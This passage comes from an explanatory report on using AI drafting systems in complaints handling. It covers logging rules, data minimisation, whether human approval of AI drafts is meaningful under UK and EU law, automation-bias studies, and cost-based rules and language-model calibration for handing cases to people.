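The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman investigates complaints about the NHS in England and UK government departments. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) requires staff to log "all prompts, queries, inputs and outputs" and keep them for the period set in the Ombudsman's retention schedule. Trained staff must review and validate any AI output used in an investigation before it enters formal casework. The policy also treats an inaccurate AI summary as a reportable incident, giving the example of one that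 would affect a complainant if a caseworker relied on it unchecked.

This covers much of what a reviewer would need in Ms Hale's case, including the faulty summary. The policy does not specifically require staff to record the model version, their own edits or the time they spent. It is also a statement of intent from February 2026, and a reviewer would need the logs kept under it to judge how well staff follow it.

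### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. A bank in Dublin would have to consider the Act, but the Act does not cover a UK bank using the same software to answer a UK customer.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary complaints handling. In financial services it covers assessing people's creditworthiness and setting prices for life and health insurance, so a tool that drafts replies about late fees falls outside it. But if the Dublin bank's system rescored an applicant who complained about a declined loan, it would be assessing creditworthiness. Public authorities are more likely to be covered, because the European Commission classes systems as high-risk when they determine whether someone should receive or lose essential benefits. A tool that recommends restoring a stopped benefit after a complaint would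 probably qualify.

Under *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act, a system that helps a dispute-resolution body interpret facts or apply the law is also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An ombudsman who issues binding awards would meet that condition, but one who only makes suggestions might not. The European Commission gives examples, mostly about courts, of which systems count as high-risk and which do not.

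| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts decisions in small claims | Yes |
| Groups similar cases, finds past decisions and suggests text for the new one | Yes, when it does all three together |
| Sorts incoming claims by type | Usually exempt, unless it also recommends whether to admit them |
| Compares a human-written draft decision with the file to find facts it missed | Exempt, if it does not suggest how to resolve them |
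| Answers the public's questions about procedure and deadlines | No |

The fourth tool could have caught the omission in Ms Hale's letter, and it would be exempt from the logging duty because it only checks work that a person has already done. But a body cannot avoid the duty by having a caseworker approve every draft. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not change a system's classification under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

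These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on this list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, includes automatic logging among the postponed duties. Systems already in service by the new date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private dispute body that installs a drafting system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could therefore avoid the logging duty indefinitely. If replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change, doing so after the new date would bring the system under the duty.

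### Privacy and data minimisation

Full records also have drawbacks. Data protection law requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation. Ms Hale's record describes her finances, and other customers' records will describe illness, bereavement or domestic abuse. The record also times the handler's work to the second. The bank's risk-flag software wrongly flags 990 people a month, so three years of records would contain more than 35,000 mistaken suggestions that a customer was at serious risk.

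Cobbe and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that records made for review could expose vulnerable people if they leaked, or attract interest from the police and those running surveillance programmes. Recording everything can also make review harder, because a reviewer may be unable to find what matters. They therefore ask for records that are accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the people who may demand an account.

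The health service ombudsman's policy requires both full logging and minimal use of personal data. The two are compatible if the organisation limits what it gives the model, because the log then contains less personal data. To answer Ms Hale, the system needs the due date, the date the payment arrived, the date of her instruction and the fee. If the bank gives it five years of statements instead, both the search and the log will be intrusive. Minimisation can also go too far. The system that refused her refund used very little data and lacked the one date that mattered.

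The bank can reduce the remaining risk by controlling who uses the record and for what. Lending and marketing staff don't need to see a risk flag raised during a complaint, so the bank can restrict these flags to complaints staff and reviewers. It should log every access, as Cobbe and colleagues recommend, and delete the record once the retention period and any dispute have ended. The record should exclude some material entirely, such as all-day recordings of a handler's screen or statements kept in case they prove useful.

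Customers such as Ms Hale can also ask for a copy of their personal data, so the bank needs to be able to find it among 720,000 records and provide it in a form they can understand. Cobbe and colleagues note that many organisations appear poorly prepared to do this.

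## Human oversight: when a reviewer's approval counts

At the invented bank, an AI system drafts replies, and the bank sends them only after a handler approves them. A handler approved the refusal of Ms Hale's claim 40 seconds after opening it. The bank would probably defend that approval by arguing that its staff, rather than its software, control what customers receive, because a person approves every draft, can see any errors in it and is free to correct them.

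A good handler on a quiet day may investigate a complaint before approving the response, but approval can also mean just pressing a button. Handlers may miss errors even when they have the information to spot them. They may also be free to reword a letter but have no authority to refund £25.

### The legal test for a human decision

UK data protection law uses "meaningful human involvement" as the test for whether a person took a decision. The test is in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted these articles, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

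Under Article 22A, a decision is "based solely on automated processing" if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, so a decision that somebody signed can still count as solely automated. Anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

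The other articles govern significant decisions that are solely automated. Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify kinds of case in which a person is or is not meaningfully involved.

Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data, such as information on health. An organisation needs the person's explicit consent to base a solely automated significant decision even partly on such data, unless a contract or the law provides grounds for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Customers often volunteer this information in complaints. If a customer writes "I missed the payment because I was in hospital", and the model relies on that sentence to refuse a significant claim, a careless approval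 could put the bank in breach.

For other data, the law now permits solely automated decisions if the safeguards are in place. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Rubber-stamping an automated decision is therefore not illegal in itself, but a bank that wrongly believes its staff are making the decisions may never set up the safeguards.

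In *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, sets out what it expects of a person who reviews automated decision-making (ADM). The reviewer should review the decision while they can still affect the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO expects this for every decision about a person, along with a record of how the human was involved.

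The table applies these criteria to some awkward cases at the bank.

| What the person does | Meaningful involvement? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the email, checks the transfer log, agrees with the draft and changes nothing | Yes | She considered the relevant facts and could have changed the outcome |
| Reads only the draft and changes "Dear Customer" to "Dear Ms Hale" | No | Her edit has nothing to do with the decision |
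| Investigates for ten minutes, but only her manager can grant a refund, and he approves the refusal unread | No | She had no authority, and he did not look |
| Reads 20 of 500 refusals and releases them all | For the 20 at most | The other 480 customers got no review |
| Writes the system's instructions but sees no cases | No | She finished before there was a decision to influence |
| Investigates fully after the customer objects | Not in the original decision | The bank had already applied it, though her work may count as the human intervention that Article 22C requires |

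Ms Hale's handler saw only the summary and the draft. Even if the handler had full authority to pay the refund, she did not consider the relevant data, so the refusal probably counts as solely automated.

Whether it was significant is less clear. Most people can absorb the loss of £25. But the ICO includes financial circumstances and creditworthiness among the factors to consider, and warns that a decision with little effect on most people can matter a great deal to someone at risk. Unless an organisation can confidently separate the people it will seriously affect from everyone else, the ICO says it should apply the safeguards to all of them. The bank's risk-flag software misses 20 of the 200 people at serious risk each month, so the bank cannot claim that confidence. The cautious course is to apply the safeguards to every refusal that a handler has not properly reviewed, including any among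 the 12,000 automated replies. (The FCA's duty to investigate applies regardless of how data protection law classifies the decision.)

The ICO's criteria come from a draft of 31 March 2026, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes as open to consultation. Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the consultation closed on 29 May, that final guidance is due in the summer, and that a statutory code is not expected to take effect until 2027. Organisations should check the current wording before designing a process around it. Courts must take the code into account, so it will carry more weight than the guidance.

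### When organisations think people are deciding

The bank risks making a mistake that many employers appear to have made already. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most of the 30 had described their tools as decision support.

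In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks each job applicant red, amber or green. The manager can open every applicant's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. But she reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one.

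One process can therefore involve meaningful human review for some applicants but not for others. The people who miss out on a proper review also have the most to lose from a wrong score. At the bank, a handler might read a draft offering £500 closely but approve a £25 refusal in seconds, because only the offer costs the bank money. Her average review time across all drafts might still look adequate.

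The ICO's evidence comes from a small number of employers in one field and does not show how common the problem is in complaints handling. But the conditions are much the same, with a person having to get through a large queue of cases using a machine's recommendations. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

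Fines can be very large in the European Union, where the older and stricter rule still applies. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* explains that the authority found no meaningful human involvement in these decisions.

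Uber has appealed. It says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge deactivations (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*). The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that UK law is now more permissive, but that Uber's process would still not necessarily have been lawful there (*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026).

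### How often reviewers notice a planted error

The legal test is whether a reviewer considered the right facts and could have changed the outcome. Whether she would have noticed an error is an empirical question. The main obstacle to noticing errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The closest experiment to complaints handling comes from medicine. Biro and colleagues published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, and the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 messages from fictitious patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. The doctors could edit the drafts before "sending" them. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors.

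Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One had a mistake in a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor corrected all four. No more than seven doctors caught any one error, and five caught the error about the child with diabetes.

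Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor checked the substance, so a bank should not count "drafts changed by staff" as errors caught.

Nineteen of the doctors found the drafts helpful, 18 said they trusted the tool's performance, and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have grown less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment cannot confirm it because it did not vary the share of faulty drafts.

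No group of doctors wrote their replies unaided, so some of the 20 might have made similar mistakes without AI. The sample is also small, and the average catch rate of one-third could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. Doctors may also be less careful in an exercise that can't harm a real patient.

Other differences suggest that handlers at a bank would do worse. More than a fifth of the drafts in the experiment had errors, far more than a bank would tolerate, and people who rarely see errors have less reason to expect one. The doctors could also find the signs of the clot and the diabetes by reading the patients' messages carefully, whereas Ms Hale's handler would have had to open a transfer log that her screen did not show.

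### Drafts in everyday use

Clinicians using these tools with real patients look much less passive. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts.

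This is evidence that people don't accept whatever a machine gives them, but it is weaker evidence that they catch its errors. A clinician may discard a draft because it is too long or sounds unlike her, then miss a mistake in the one she keeps. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports a large study of a patient portal in which both errors and unnecessary details could leave doctors with more editing.

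The setting also matters because these clinicians, like the technical support agents, were free to ignore the draft and write their own reply, while a handler at the bank must justify doing so.

TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same New York research, puts the saving at about 20 seconds a reply. If that is 7%, a reply normally took nearly five minutes. The clinicians spent almost as long with a draft as without one, presumably because most of the work was understanding the message and deciding what to say. A bank that expects its handlers to approve a draft in a tenth of the time it takes to write a reply is expecting them to skip that work.

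### What 30 seconds buys

The bank's handlers approve 8,000 AI drafts a month. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes about 667 hours, the work of four or five full-time handlers. At 30 seconds each, it takes about 67 hours, less than half of one handler's monthly hours.

Suppose 4% of the drafts are wrong, which is 320 a month. If handlers catch 40% of those, slightly better than the doctors' average, they correct 128 and the bank sends 192 wrong replies with a person's name on the approval. The table compares this with a slower review, in which we assume that five minutes with the evidence at hand would raise the catch rate to 80%.

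| | 30 seconds a draft | Five minutes a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time a month | 67 hours | 667 hours |
| Errors caught | 128 | 256 |
| Wrong replies sent | 192 | 64 |
| Staff time per error caught | 31 minutes | 2.6 hours |

The extra 600 hours catch another 128 errors, at nearly five hours each. That is a lot of time to catch a misspelt name, but little to catch a wrongful refusal that would otherwise go to the ombudsman. The 80% catch rate is also an assumption. If the screen shows only the draft and a summary, a handler could study both for five minutes without learning about the late transfer. If the slower review raised the catch rate only to 45%, it would catch 16 more errors, at almost 38 hours each.

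Reviewers can also introduce errors. If handlers wrongly change just 1% of the 7,680 correct drafts, they create about 77 new mistakes, so their 128 corrections reduce the total number of errors by only 51. This is another reason not to reward handlers simply for changing drafts.

Handlers have an understandable reason to trust the drafts. A handler who approved all 8,000 without reading them would be right 96% of the time. She would rarely hear about the other 4%, because most customers who get a wrong refusal do not complain again, so she would learn from experience that checking is a waste of time.

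### The allegations against Cigna

The best-known allegation of approval without real review concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described a Cigna system called PxDx that checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those the company accepted for the test or procedure. When the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to deny. Citing internal documents, the reporters wrote that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, one handler could approve all the bank's 8,000 drafts in two hours and 40 minutes.

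Cigna disputed this account. It said that PxDx was simple technology and not AI, that it checked the codes on common, low-cost procedures to help pay doctors faster, and that it denied nobody care because the check took place after treatment. (A patient could still receive the bill.)

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California, and in March 2025 a judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish how carefully Cigna's doctors had worked. The average of 1.2 seconds may also be misleading, because if doctors signed denials in batches, someone might have spent several minutes considering a batch before releasing it. Even then, approving a list would not have allowed them to assess each patient's need for a test.

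Cigna's reply that its system was simple would carry some weight under the ICO's draft. The ICO distinguishes a system that evaluates personal information from one that only applies a rule a person has already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Rejecting a claim because its code is missing from a list might count as only applying a rule. Using a language model to work out what Ms Hale is complaining about would not, because the model has to interpret her email.

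### Free to correct, at what price?

A handler is free to correct a draft only if she can change the outcome without being penalised for it. Suppose approving takes one click, while rejecting means choosing a reason from a menu, rewriting the letter and asking a manager to authorise the refund. If rejecting takes ten minutes and the bank expects 30 seconds a draft, each rejection takes as long as 20 approvals. Rejecting drafts then lowers her measured productivity, which gives her a reason to approve bad ones even if the bank never tells her to.

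Some limits on a handler's freedom are reasonable. A bank may want a second person to approve refunds above £1,000, and it should want two customers with the same complaint to get the same answer. Where such limits apply, the person with the authority to decide also has to look at the evidence, or the decision is no longer meaningfully human.

Authority over individual complaints also does not let a reviewer fix the drafting system. Ms Hale's handler could have refunded the £25, but she could not have connected the transfer log to the drafting system, so the same omission would have appeared in the next customer's draft. The handler's corrections help future customers only if somebody collects them and can change the system.

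### From approval to control

Ben Green makes this criticism more generally in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also found that, by assuming people can, the policies make it seem acceptable to use faulty algorithms without fixing the underlying problems.

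The bank's handlers stop 128 wrong replies a month, so even imperfect review is better than none if the drafts would be equally good either way. That is a fair answer to Green's first point, but his second is that the drafts may be worse when they are reviewed. If the bank would have accepted no more than 2% errors from a system that sent its replies unreviewed, but accepted 4% because "a handler checks everything", it would send 192 wrong replies a month with review, compared with 160 without it.

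Green proposes moving from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the people supervising it could do so effectively. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this promising. A private bank has no democratic process, but it could easily adopt the first part by testing whether its handlers catch errors before relying on them.

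There is a related dispute in EU law on online platforms about what people should supervise. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act lets users complain about platform decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. Under Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and may not leave the decisions entirely to software.

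In Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that "supervision" in the DSA can mean overseeing the system as a whole, although most readers would take it to mean that a person looks at each complaint. They point out that the law's introductory text makes complaint-handling systems, not individual complaints, subject to human review. They also think overseeing the system would work better, because overworked moderators would mostly approve the software's decisions, whereas well-trained experts studying representative samples could find its faults and have them fixed. The experts would still individually review the most serious cases, such as people losing their accounts.

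Their reading is hard to reconcile with the text of Article 20(6), which applies the words "not solely on the basis of automated means" to decisions. If software decides a complaint and an expert examines a sample a week later, that decision still seems to have been based solely on the software. Their practical argument is stronger, at least for finding faults that affect many people, but checking a sample does little for a complainant whose case is outside it. This is why the ICO does not accept occasional spot-checks as meaningful human involvement.

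A UK bank can combine both positions, because it is allowed to make solely automated decisions if it provides the safeguards. It could acknowledge that some of its drafts are not properly reviewed, tell the affected customers, offer them a person on request, and use the time saved to review fewer cases thoroughly. It would still need to decide which cases to hand over to a person.

The AI Act also deals with automation bias, but places much of the responsibility on the system's supplier. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect unexpected results, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. It also requires that they be able to override the output or stop the system. Ordinary complaints handling is not a high-risk use, so few complaints departments will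 have to comply, but the article is still a useful checklist.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find this duty hard to enforce. They also argue that the focus on suppliers neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. For example, a supplier can put the warning "AI can make mistakes" above every draft, but it can't control whether the bank gives handlers only 30 seconds to check each one.

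### Making approval mean more

The bank could try four changes. The first is to plant test errors, which would help it judge whether the other three work. Staff would write faulty drafts for closed cases with a known correct outcome and mix them into the queue, with a block on sending any that handlers approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

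With 100 planted errors a month, the bank could measure a catch rate of 40% to within about ten percentage points. It needs this measurement to interpret its corrections. If handlers correct 128 real drafts in a month, they might have caught every error, or they might have caught only 40% of 320 errors.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Handlers who catch every misspelt name may still miss an omitted transfer, and staff soon learn to recognise unrealistic errors. With ten handlers, 100 tests a month gives only ten results each, too few to judge anyone's performance, so the bank would do better to use the results to improve the screen and the staffing.

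Handlers could also judge the complaint before they see the AI's draft. The handler would read the original email and the evidence, record the outcome she thinks is right, and only then open the draft. This would make it harder for the draft to shape her view of the facts. Medical Economics gives that kind of influence as one explanation for the doctors' misses. Ms Hale's handler would have read about the late transfer before she read the refusal. If a handler disagreed with the draft, she would also know where to look again.

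This would use up most of the time that drafting saves, so the bank might limit it to refusals. If a quarter of the drafts were refusals, reviewing those for five minutes each and the rest for 30 seconds would take about 217 hours a month, a third of the time needed to review every draft slowly. But the bank would be relying on the system's label to choose which drafts get the slow review, so a refusal labelled as "information" would get only 30 seconds. A bored handler could also type "refuse" every time before opening the draft. Biro and colleagues did not test this method, so the bank would have to compare its catch rate with and without it.

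Protected time is simpler to arrange but easy to do badly. If the software disables the approve button for three minutes, handlers will read something else while they wait. The bank would do better to employ enough people for the review it claims to carry out, and to stop treating approvals per hour as a measure of good work. Shorter sessions might also help, if long runs of sound drafts do make people less vigilant. Handlers also need the transfer log on the screen, because the extra time is of little use without it.

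Finally, the bank can make it as easy to overrule a draft as to approve one. Handlers could have the authority to refund fees up to a fixed amount, and could have to give a reason for an approval as well as for a rejection. "Transfer log checked, no earlier instruction" takes only a few seconds to write after a proper check, and is awkward to write without one. (Whether a handler or the bank answers for a wrong approval is a matter of accountability.)

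The bank should track how often each handler overrules the system, but it should not set a target, because that would encourage handlers to change good drafts. A low rate is a reason to investigate. If a handler overrules none of 2,000 drafts, and those drafts have the typical error rate, she has approved about 80 wrong ones. She may instead have been given easier cases, and planting a few errors in her drafts would help the bank find out whether she catches them.

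## Handover: when a case should pass to a person

In a handover, an automated system passes a case to a person with the authority to decide it. Handover matters most for the 12,000 customers a month who get an automated reply from the invented bank, because no handler sees their complaints unless something triggers one. Handlers already see the other 8,000 complaints, but they only approve draft replies and do not take over the cases.

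*SCOPE* (2026), which describes a way to turn written policies into checking programs, includes a test for handovers in chat replies. A reply counts as a handover if it transfers the customer to a live person, opens a ticket for a human specialist, says that a person will be in touch, or links directly to a live chat with one. A phone number or a link to a help page does not count, presumably because the customer then has to start again. The program checks separately whether a handover was warranted and whether it took place, so it can catch both unnecessary handovers and missing ones.

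This test leaves out whether the person has the authority to resolve the complaint. If the chatbot transfers Ms Hale to someone who can only repeat the late-fee policy, nobody has taken over her case. The same is true if her ticket sits unread for a month. The bank should therefore count a handover as complete only when a handler who can refund the fee opens the case.

### Five triggers

A trigger is a condition that makes the system hand a case to a person. The bank can define some triggers before it receives any complaints, but others depend on measurements.

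| Trigger | Example at the bank | Can the bank fix it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject: what the case is about | A bereavement or a court hearing | Yes, as a list |
| Effect: what the reply would do | It refuses a claim, or offers less than the customer asked for | Yes, as a rule |
| Uncertainty: how unsure the system is | The email mentions both a fee and a transfer | No, the bank has to measure how often such replies are wrong |
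| Request: what the complainant asks for | "Can I speak to someone?" | Yes, as a rule |
| Failure: how long the exchange has gone nowhere | The customer has explained the late transfer three times | Partly: the bank can set a limit, but has to test which limit works |

A list of subjects for handover depends on software recognising them, and the bank's risk flags miss some of the people they should find. The bank can more easily control the effect of a reply because it decides what its own messages do. It can send every refusal to a handler, whatever the amount, as long as the system can't relabel refusals as information.

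The bank should interpret requests for a person generously, because customers who want one also write things like "is anybody actually reading this?" Treating a doubtful message as a request risks a few minutes of a handler's time, but a customer whose real request is mistaken for a figure of speech may give up.

To handle failing exchanges, the customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps count of the clarifying questions it asks and of requests for a handover. A language model can propose a handover, but whether it happens depends on fixed rules that use these counts. So a customer who writes "this was obviously human error" will not be passed to a person just because the message contains the word "human".

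The design has two drawbacks for complaints. The counts reset when the subject changes. Ms Hale's complaint moves between a fee and a transfer, so a system that treated these as separate subjects might never reach its limit. Rules that allow the system to refuse a clear request for a person would also be unlawful in some places.

Any one trigger should be enough to pass a case to a person. Even if the system is 99% sure that a refusal is correct, a customer who asks for a person should get one. Uncertainty matters only when no other trigger applies, and for those cases the bank needs a way to decide how unsure the system must be before a handler takes over.

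### The cost rule

In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for a yes-or-no question in which a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a smaller penalty, c. The classifier should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. If c is 0.2, it answers "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and declines in between.

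Under Chow's rule, a case should pass to a person when p × L is greater than c, where p is the chance that the automated reply is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong reply, and c is the added cost of human handling. L varies between cases because a complaint can involve any sum of money.

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) identifies Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision-maker, here the person, is always right. Research on "learning to defer", which trains a system to choose between answering and asking an expert, drops that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the penalty for asking depends on both the expert's answer and the correct one, so the expert's errors count as well. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) also adds a penalty for consulting each expert.

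Let q be the chance that the handler is wrong. An automated reply then has an expected cost of p × L, and a handler's reply has an expected cost of q × L + c. Handing over is cheaper when

(p − q) × L > c

or, dividing by L, when p is greater than q + c/L. Suppose the bank's handlers are wrong 1% of the time when they investigate properly, and each handover costs £12.

| Loss from a wrong reply (L) | c/L | Hand over when p is above |
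|---|---|---|
| £30 | 40% | 41% |
| £300 | 4% | 5% |
| £3,000 | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The bank doesn't need to know p exactly. If the threshold is 5%, the case goes to a handler whether the chance of error is 8% or 20%.

The bank cannot know L until it has investigated the complaint. Ms Hale's £25 fee alone would put her case in the top row, where the rule would let the software send replies that are wrong 40% of the time. But if one late-fee complaint in ten hides a £3,000 problem, such as a mortgage refused because of a false late-payment mark, and the rest involve £30, the average loss is £327 and the threshold falls to 4.7%. Almost all of that average comes from the rare £3,000 cases, so a bank that sets L from the amount claimed will hand over far too few complaints.

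The value of q also depends on what the handler can see. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, the system chooses both an expert and a source of information for that expert, and the right information can turn a poor choice of expert into the best one. Suppose a handler costs £10 and is wrong 8% of the time without the transfer log, but costs £12 and is wrong 1% of the time with it. When £300 is at stake, the expected cost is £34 without the log and £15 with it. Giving the log to the drafting system might be cheaper still, because it would lower p and make some handovers unnecessary.

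### What breaks the rule

L has to include the whole loss from a wrong refusal, whoever bears it. The bank would naturally count its own losses, but a wrong refusal mostly hurts the customer. If the refusal costs a customer £300 and only one customer in ten pursues it far enough to make the bank pay, the bank's expected loss is £30. Its threshold then rises from 5% to 41%, and its accountants will see no error in the calculation.

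The rule also treats c as fixed, but it changes in a busy week. If handlers can take on 400 cases a day and the system sends them 480, the backlog reaches 800 cases after ten working days, and each new case waits two days. An accurate value of c would include that delay to other cases. Handlers may also make more mistakes when they hurry. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the system's chance of error with the expert's at that moment, instead of with a long-run average.

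If the pressure doubled c to £24 and raised q to 3%, the threshold for a £300 loss would rise from 5% to 11%. The bank would then automate more replies just when a fault was bringing in more complaints, and it would treat two customers with the same problem differently because one wrote in June and the other in July. It would usually be fairer to keep the threshold, acknowledge the complaint with an honest date for the reply, and use the time the deadlines allow.

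The calculation should not include customers' legal rights. If the law entitles a customer to deal with a person, the bank cannot refuse because p is only 3%. It must also meet its duty to investigate, even when an investigation costs more than the fee in dispute.

### Whether language models know when they are wrong

The rule depends on a reliable value for p. A system is calibrated if, among the replies it rates as 5% likely to be wrong, about 5% are wrong. If the bank's system understates every p by five percentage points, some cases that should go to a handler will get an automated reply. The avoidable cost of each is at most 5% of L, which is £1.50 when £30 is at stake and £150 when £3,000 is at stake. Poor calibration therefore does the most damage in high-value cases, where the bank most needs the rule to work.

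Some large services already pass cases to human agents when the AI system's confidence is low, including the one described in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026).

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models from four families decide, after making a prediction, whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The right answers came from real decisions by people. In most runs the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple rule on similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

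All the models passed on fewer cases as the rule's accuracy rose, but their thresholds differed widely. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or to pass the case on when accuracy was about 53%. For GPT-5-nano the figure was 91%. Llama 3.3 70B's fitted threshold was above 100%, so it tended to pass cases on however accurate the rule was. Neither size nor family predicted a model's threshold. If a bank replaced one model with another and kept the same instructions, its handovers could multiply or almost disappear.

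To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure and measured how often the model still passed cases on. By this indirect measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%). Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but was 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of comment. A single calibration figure for all the bank's complaints could be just as misleading, so the bank should check calibration separately for complaints about fees, fraud and bereavement.

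The researchers also tried stating in the prompt how much worse a wrong answer is than a handover. If it is four times as bad, the right policy is to hand over whenever accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time without this information, 76% with it, and 87% when it also did more reasoning first. The small model Qwen3.5-9B went from 62% to 64% with the information alone, and reached 79% when it also did more reasoning.

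The best results came from training on worked examples of the cost calculation, after which Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes, even on the film task, which its training had left out. But the prompt still contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to read a number and multiply it. Without that figure, its score fell to about 84% because it made up its own accuracy figures. A complaints department has no such figure for a new kind of complaint until it has checked many replies by hand, which is harder than teaching a model the arithmetic.

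None of these tasks is complaints handling, and several of the models are small or well behind the best available in October 2026. Newer models may be better calibrated, but differences of this size between models in the same family are a good reason to test each one before use.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an AI agent that questions customers and routes their cases in a regulated business, and reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers. The developers ran the tests themselves and included synthetic scenarios, so the agent may do worse with real customers. In the same tests, automated scores agreed with human ratings 76–92% of the time on objective criteria but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, so frustration looks like an unreliable trigger for handover.

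### What happens after a late handover

Another field experiment at the retailer Alibaba shows what happens when software passes a chat to a person after the customer becomes frustrated. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. The company randomly chose 302 of them to supervise an AI system handling standard enquiries while they continued their ordinary chats. A monitoring program passed the AI's chats to the supervisor when it detected trouble, and supervisors could also step in unprompted.

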